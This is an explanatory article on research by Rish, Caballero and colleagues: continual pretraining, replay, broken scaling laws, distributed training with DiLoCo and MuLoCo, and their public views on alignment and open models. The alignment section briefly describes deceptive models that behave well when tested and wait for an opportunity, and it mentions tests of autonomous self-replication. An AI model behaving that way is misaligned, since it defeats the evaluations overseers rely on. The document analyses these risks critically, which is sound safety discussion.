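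Replay required extra compute in these experiments because the models still saw all the new data. If a share r of each batch is old text, the compute per new token rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 1.33 for 25% replay and 2 for 50%. Abbes and colleagues therefore compared spending additional compute on replay with spending it on a larger model. They found that 25% replay was a better use of compute than more parameters, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

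### Use in other models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Updating such a model adds a risk that the router will send old kinds of text to the wrong experts or overload some of them. *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the bank Capital One, examined whether routers make forgetting worse and whether they keep the load balanced on old data. *LEGO*, a 2026 method from another group, adds new experts for new subjects because naive updating can overwrite the router.

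Updating seems to have worked well for at least one large model of this type. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese open-weight model for programming, as an example of their techniques in use. By their account, DeepSeek took a version of an earlier model whose learning rate had not yet decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

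Their second example is Zamba, which combines a transformer with another type of network. Its developers re-warmed and re-decayed the learning rate over 50 billion tokens of high-quality text, with 60% replay, and its MMLU score improved. This makes the poor MMLU result at 10 billion parameters less worrying, although only about 20 billion of those tokens were new.

Both cases suggest that the techniques work at larger scales or in other types of network, but they are weaker evidence of the paper's influence. Zamba is not an independent example, since Ibrahim and Quentin Anthony are also among its authors. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has no authors in common with the paper, but DeepSeek could have arrived at the same approach by itself, because replay dates from the early 1990s and starting from a model whose learning rate is still high avoids re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues do not compare either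 model's training with full retraining.

### Whether heavily trained models can still be updated

The paper's influence on later research is easier to see. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) write that their method mainly follows that of Ibrahim and colleagues. Their result is less encouraging, because the longer a model has trained on its first dataset, the less it gains from each increase in training on the second.

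Liew and Kato carried out more than 450 runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. For continual pretraining, they started with general web text and moved to code or mathematics. The following formula fitted the loss on the new data best:

L = A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + E

D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, E is the error floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. More first-stage training lowers the loss through D1^(−α1), so the model starts the second stage from a better position. But it also makes the exponent of D2 less negative, so the loss falls more slowly as D2 grows.

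The size of the effect varied. For a model of 100 million parameters moving to code, α3 was 0.004, so ten times more first-stage training weakens the exponent by 0.004 × ln 10, or about 0.009. If the second stage is then made ten times longer, the loss above that floor ends up about 2% higher than it would have been without the extra first-stage training. For mathematics, α3 was 0.017, and the same calculation gives 9%. The effect also appeared with 25% replay, and when training resumed before the learning rate had decayed, so an infinite schedule probably doesn't avoid it.

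Taken literally, the formula implies that a model with less first-stage training will eventually overtake a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this in a related setting, where they doubled a model's size by copying its layers before the second stage. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, a model with 74 billion first-stage tokens led one with 9 billion by 0.008. After 258 billion, it still led, but by only 0.004. In a test with much smaller models, random variation was too large to tell which was ahead.

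They also found that training from scratch eventually beat reuse, but only for these enlarged models. They did not compare continual pretraining with full retraining on both datasets, and they measured loss only on the new data.

The two results therefore don't conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an updated model could match a retrained one on old and new data together after a fixed first stage of training, while Liew and Kato studied how the benefit of the second stage changes as the first gets longer. A heavily trained model can improve more slowly in the second stage and still finish ahead. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that starting from earlier versions of Pythia gave worse results on SlimPajama than starting from the finished model.

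The small model in the 2024 paper was trained on 300 billion tokens in the first stage, about 740 per parameter, compared with roughly 20 in the Chinchilla recommendation. It still matched full retraining after the switch to German. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 31 tokens per parameter. Developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens, so the larger test provides little evidence of how a big, heavily trained model would respond to a major change of data.

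Saturation could also reduce the saving from repeated updates. In the example with four datasets, the model has already processed 300 billion tokens when the last dataset arrives, so it may learn less from it than from the second. Continual pretraining would still process 600 billion fewer tokens, but a developer might have to use some of that saving for longer updates to reach the same loss.

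## Public arguments about alignment, compute and open models

In two interviews in 2022, Caballero argued that predicting how models scale is necessary for making them safe. Rish has mostly argued publicly for open models and against heavy regulation. Gupta, Ibrahim and Thérien's papers with them are about training methods, and co-authorship is not evidence that the three share Caballero's or Rish's views on AI risk.

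Caballero made his arguments mainly in unscripted conversation, so his exact words probably deserve less weight than his reasoning. In the reader comments on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a write-up of the second interview, Krueger mentioned Caballero's "unusual communication style" but vouched for the research.

### Alignment as inverse scaling

Caballero told The Inside View in 2022 that all alignment problems are inverse scaling problems. He used the AI company Anthropic's definition of alignment, which is making models helpful, honest and harmless. Inverse scaling normally means that performance gets worse as models grow, but Caballero used the term more loosely, for anything that does not improve steadily with compute, data and parameters.

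His main examples were interpretability, or how well people can understand what happens inside a model, and controllability. He said that OpenAI's image model CLIP had become easier to interpret with scale, because its internal concepts made more sense. But a superintelligent system might use concepts that people can't follow, just as dogs can't follow calculus. His argument then runs as follows:

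1. The properties that matter for alignment may improve with scale for a long time and then get worse.
2. A method that prevents this in small models is only useful if it still works in much larger ones.
3. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so researchers need a formula that predicts downstream performance, including changes of direction.

Suppose that, with some safety method in place, the share of harmful answers is 0.1·x^(−0.1) + 0.001·x^0.6, where x is the model's size in billions of parameters. The share is 10.1% at 1 billion parameters, 8.3% at 10 billion and 7.9% at 100 billion. A power law fitted to these three points predicts about 7% at a trillion, but the formula gives 11.3%, which is higher than the smallest model's share.

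The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is too broad a claim about alignment. A property can improve steadily and still be a problem. If the rate of harmful actions falls tenfold while people give the system a thousand times as many tasks, the number of harmful actions rises a hundredfold.

The third premise requires a formula that works on measures of alignment, and there is some evidence that BNSL does. Rish (2024) said in a conference keynote, *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, that BNSL had captured and extrapolated alignment measurements from Anthropic's papers as well as ordinary performance. It still cannot predict a sharp break, and it can be applied only where there is a measure of alignment.

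Caballero admitted in the first interview that measurement was the hard part, a point he credited to the researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. A deceptive model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do otherwise, and he did not know how anyone would test for that. He thought it might take counterintuitive thought experiments, and said some people hoped to find the "deception circuits" inside the network.

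This concession weakens the argument more than Caballero seemed to think. If a model behaves well because it can tell when people are testing it, measured deception could fall smoothly while its real tendency to deceive grew. A more accurate curve would then make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. The argument works for something like toxicity, which people can count, but not yet for deception, which he expected to be "really hard".

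In the second interview, the host asked whether training models close to a break in order to predict it might produce a deceptive model. Caballero replied that the change does not become dramatic until after the break. His reply is reasonable if deception grows gradually and researchers can recognise a little of it, but recognising it raises the measurement problem again.

Dangerous abilities are easier to measure than hidden intentions. In an online comment, Caballero asked whether ARC, a group that had tested models for autonomous replication (the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help), had plotted that ability against training compute. In the 2026 UNSL paper, Caballero and colleagues also base their safety argument on abilities, writing that predicting the emergence of new capabilities is essential for responsible development. This claim is narrower than the one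 from 2022 and much easier to defend.

### Whether better predictions also speed up AI

The host of the first interview objected that Caballero's formulas could do harm by speeding up AI development. Caballero accepted that this was a fair concern, but replied that any lasting work on capabilities or alignment needs good predictions of downstream performance, and that alignment research would be "very contrived" without them.

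The host then pointed out that Kaplan or someone else would find the formulas anyway. Caballero wasn't sure. Anthropic had just published a paper describing some abilities as unpredictable, and he didn't believe it.

His reply shows at most that both kinds of research need the formulas, not that alignment gains more from them. And if he was right that others had given up on prediction, his work made more of a difference to capabilities too. Rish has openly described the commercial use of scaling laws. In the 2024 keynote, she called them an "investment tool" that lets a company like OpenAI compare engineering options, pick the one that scales best and build its system faster.

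The harm, like the benefit, is probably modest because fitting a broken neural scaling law (BNSL) requires many training runs near a break in the curve, and large companies can already afford to fit their own curves.

### The fastest path to AGI

Caballero based his advice to people worried about safety on his view of competition. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. There may be several ways to build it, but he thought the economic and military rewards were so large that developers would take the fastest one, whatever anyone else wanted, and that safety methods designed for a slower route would go unused.

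Safety-minded people should therefore identify the fastest route early and reduce its "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. In the first interview, Caballero suggested working out which organisation would be best at funding supercomputers, then getting as many alignment researchers as possible to "infiltrate" it.

Caballero and colleagues included a version of this argument in their slides for the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference. The slides list all four BNSL authors, but Caballero had already made the argument on his own. The slides add that compute is probably the bottleneck for capabilities, while data and measurement are the bottleneck for alignment. If so, the organisation with the most money for compute will remove the first bottleneck but do little about the second. Alignment would then be most likely to fall behind on the route Caballero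 recommended.

The most serious objection is that lowering the tax may not be enough. Reed, summarising a podcast interview, reports that the guest thinks AI progress should slow down now and safety researchers should move into government. The guest considers AI companies' alignment plans plausible, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. Experiments stop being informative once models become better than their supervisors. Developers also notice a weak model and try again, but they may not be able to undo a serious alignment failure.

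In Caballero's terms, the point at which models become more capable than their supervisors could be a break in the scaling curve that lies beyond all the available data. Researchers at the leading company could make a safety method almost free and still not know whether it would work after that point.

Caballero might answer that slowing down isn't realistic. One reason for doubt, raised in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, is that calls to slow down might mainly affect the most conscientious developers. Government rules could avoid this within one country, though not between rival countries. Caballero expected governments to intensify the race, but he did not argue that they could not restrain it.

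### Caballero's 2022 forecast

Although Caballero is known for the slogan "scale is all you need", in the first interview, in 2022, he gave a median date of 2040 for the arrival of AGI. He put the chance of its arriving by about 2035 at 10%.

Caballero thought AGI would need to learn from video as well as text to do things like robotics. Video seemed to scale much worse than text, and he did not expect hardware to improve enough within five years. The host suggested that coding models might help engineers design better chips. Caballero conceded that this could bring AGI within ten years, but not five. He had already been surprised by how soon models did interesting mathematics, which was supposed to scale especially badly according to Hendrycks's extrapolations.

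In November he said he did not expect AI to improve itself very quickly before a "sinister stumble", an earlier failure that people would notice. Humans would still be involved the first time, he said, if only because training runs cost so much that people check on them every few days. He thought software could improve in sudden jumps but only up to a limit, while hardware would improve gradually but could keep improving for much longer.

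On a scale the host offered, he placed himself closest to Paul Christiano, less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky and less optimistic than OpenAI's Sam Altman.

### Whether the best-funded supercomputer wins

Caballero also predicted that whoever had "the best funding model for supercomputers" would build AGI first. He imagined the Beijing Academy of AI spending $40 billion to train a model with 10^15 parameters on all of YouTube, after which the United States would pay for its own out of fear of falling behind. In his view, the winner would also have to be willing to concentrate its money. He recalled Kaplan telling him that Google and Amazon had at least 10 or 100 times the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, but divided it among many teams.

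Ajeya Cotra's AI forecast estimates future compute by multiplying the amount a dollar buys by what developers will spend. Caballero objected that chips with poor connections between them contribute little to training a very large model, so he thought the speed of the fastest single supercomputer mattered more than total compute. He and the host discussed an exception, Google's PaLM model, which was trained across two machines.

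In the second interview he considered what would happen if the premise was wrong. He said that training across separate sites was inefficient, but that a new method called Git Re-Basin might make it possible to train models separately and then merge them. In the best case, he said, many people could train small open models and merge them, and the big AI companies would go bankrupt.

Thérien has since worked on a less ambitious version of the same problem. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model, and all of them exchange information after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer:

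1. Each of K workers starts with the same model. A worker can be a single machine, a rack or an entire data centre.
2. The workers train separately for H steps.
3. They average the changes in their weights.
4. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and the workers continue from there.

With H = 30, 3,000 training steps require 100 exchanges between workers instead of 3,000. But the final model gets worse as K increases, because the workers' changes partly cancel when averaged.

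Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, kept this procedure but changed each worker's optimiser from the standard AdamW to Muon. Muon treats the proposed change to a layer as a matrix, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each. It replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths about equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would each become about 1. With Muon, the average change was closer in direction to the individual workers' steps, so less of their learning cancelled out.

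The team, which included Rish, Belilovsky and, in the later version, Aaron Defazio, compared the methods on models of 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. MuLoCo beat DiLoCo at every size. Because Muon is itself a better optimiser, they also compared each method with data-parallel training using the same optimiser. With more than two workers, MuLoCo still lost less performance relative to this baseline than DiLoCo did, though both methods got worse as the number of workers rose.

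At 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo with 16 workers nearly matched MuLoCo with one, and it equalled data-parallel AdamW on language benchmarks. MuLoCo with one worker could also use batches of 16 million tokens, 4 to 16 times as large as the other methods used, without falling behind the best of them. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 19,000 steps at that batch size. With batches a quarter as large, it would take 75,000 steps, and the machines inside the worker would have to communicate after each one.

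A later paper, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), supports the gain over DiLoCo. It introduces IsoLoCo, which makes a similar correction to the average instead of to each worker's steps. With eight workers, the losses of MuLoCo, IsoLoCo and a combination of the two were within about 0.7% of one another, and all were more than 2% lower than DiLoCo's. IsoLoCo's advantage was largest with many workers, in tests of up to 128.

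These results weaken Caballero's claim about a single supercomputer more than his claim about money. Sites connected by slow links can now train one model together, but each worker still needs fast internal connections and enough memory for a full copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, his 10^15-parameter model would fill 25,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training began, so every worker would itself be a supercomputer.

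Someone still has to pay for the computation when training with MuLoCo, and rich companies can use it to connect their own data centres. Thérien and colleagues estimate that the largest compute-optimal models of the near future will have 2 to 15 trillion parameters, at least 130 times as many as the largest model they tested. In conference slides for the paper, they describe the goal as pretraining "across datacenters and over the internet". The experiments support training across data centres much more convincingly than training on volunteers' home computers.

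An audience member asked Rish about such a network after the 2024 keynote. She said slow connections would prevent a straightforward version from working, and suggested trying mixtures of experts, where links between the parts might matter less. She also pointed to hospitals, which can't pool their patients' data but might still train a shared model.

### Rish on regulation and open models

Rish is generally optimistic about AI. In December 2022, she argued that people should see AI as a way to extend human abilities instead of something to control and regulate, according to the description of MLST's podcast episode *Prof. IRINA RISH* (2022). She preferred combining human and machine intelligence to building an AI smarter than people.

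By April 2024 Rish had joined the AI Optimists, an online community. She said Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had created it when proposals to stop AI development were gaining support, and that its members wanted people to be able to use and contribute to AI without overly strict rules. She saw dangers in both uncontrolled development and too much control, and thought stopping progress might be as dangerous as the outcomes people feared. She also described a science-fiction story in which the civilisations that survive are those that proceed with caution but without fear.

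Rish treated alignment as an open problem. When asked whether to help an old woman across the road, an early version of one of her lab's image-and-text models answered no, because the woman was a burden to society. Rish wanted to train such models with human feedback and find out whether larger ones need fewer examples to learn good behaviour. She said she has no settled answer when her students ask whose values an AI should follow. She pointed to the philosopher Derek Parfit's attempt to unify the main approaches to ethics, and compared it to machine-learning methods that look for features that hold across datasets. She thought the problem might not be solvable but was worth attempting.

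Her reasons for openness were more practical. Companies had far more compute than universities, and sharing was a way to narrow the gap. She recalled inviting Kaplan, who had just co-founded Anthropic, to join an application for a government machine with 40,000 GPUs, and he replied that Anthropic already had some. She also thought open-source developers should continue training one another's models instead of starting from scratch.

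The CL-FoMo models were built for research on continual learning. The lab's project page, *Continual Learning of Foundation Models*, lists four open models with 410 million parameters and four with 9.6 billion. At each size, one model was trained on the Pile, one on SlimPajama, one on a mixture of the two and one on the two in succession. The lab reports that the larger continually trained model performed about as well as RedPajama 7B and Pythia 12B on selected benchmarks. Because all four versions are public, other researchers can study forgetting without paying for the training runs. In February 2024 the lab also released a small open model for time series, such as sequences of measurements. The code for MuLoCo and for fitting BNSL is public too.

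Compression makes open models more useful to people with ordinary computers. *Spectra* (2024) is about pretraining ternary language models, in which most weights can take only three values, such as −1, 0 and 1. A ternary weight needs at least log₂3 (about 1.58) bits instead of the usual 16. In the ideal case, that reduces the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 1.4.

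Rish also discussed efficiency in *AI & Scale*, a 2025 talk for the Foresight Institute. She described a shift from simply enlarging models to making better use of training data and using more computation when a model answers a question. She had co-founded a startup to develop more efficient models. In the longer term, she wanted to move beyond transformers to systems more like the brain. She had explained in 2024 that a brain is always active, even during sleep, while a language model does nothing until it receives an input.

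Rish acknowledged in 2024 that a company with enough money can copy any open method, use it at a larger scale and get a better model, unless scaling stops improving models. "I don't know how to successfully compete with OpenAI yet," she said.

Misuse is a more serious objection to releasing weights. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, warns that people who want humanity to disappear could give very powerful models harmful goals if they had access to them. He is talking about access in general, but open weights are the hardest kind to take back because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from training it further. The lab's own research also makes further training cheaper.

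Rish's remarks about the dangers of too much control come closest to a reply, but she made them before Bengio's talk, and they were about regulation generally. They don't explain how a developer should decide that a model is too dangerous to release. The objection has little force against the CL-FoMo models, which are small and far less capable than the systems Bengio has in mind. It would matter much more if open developers caught up with the leading companies.
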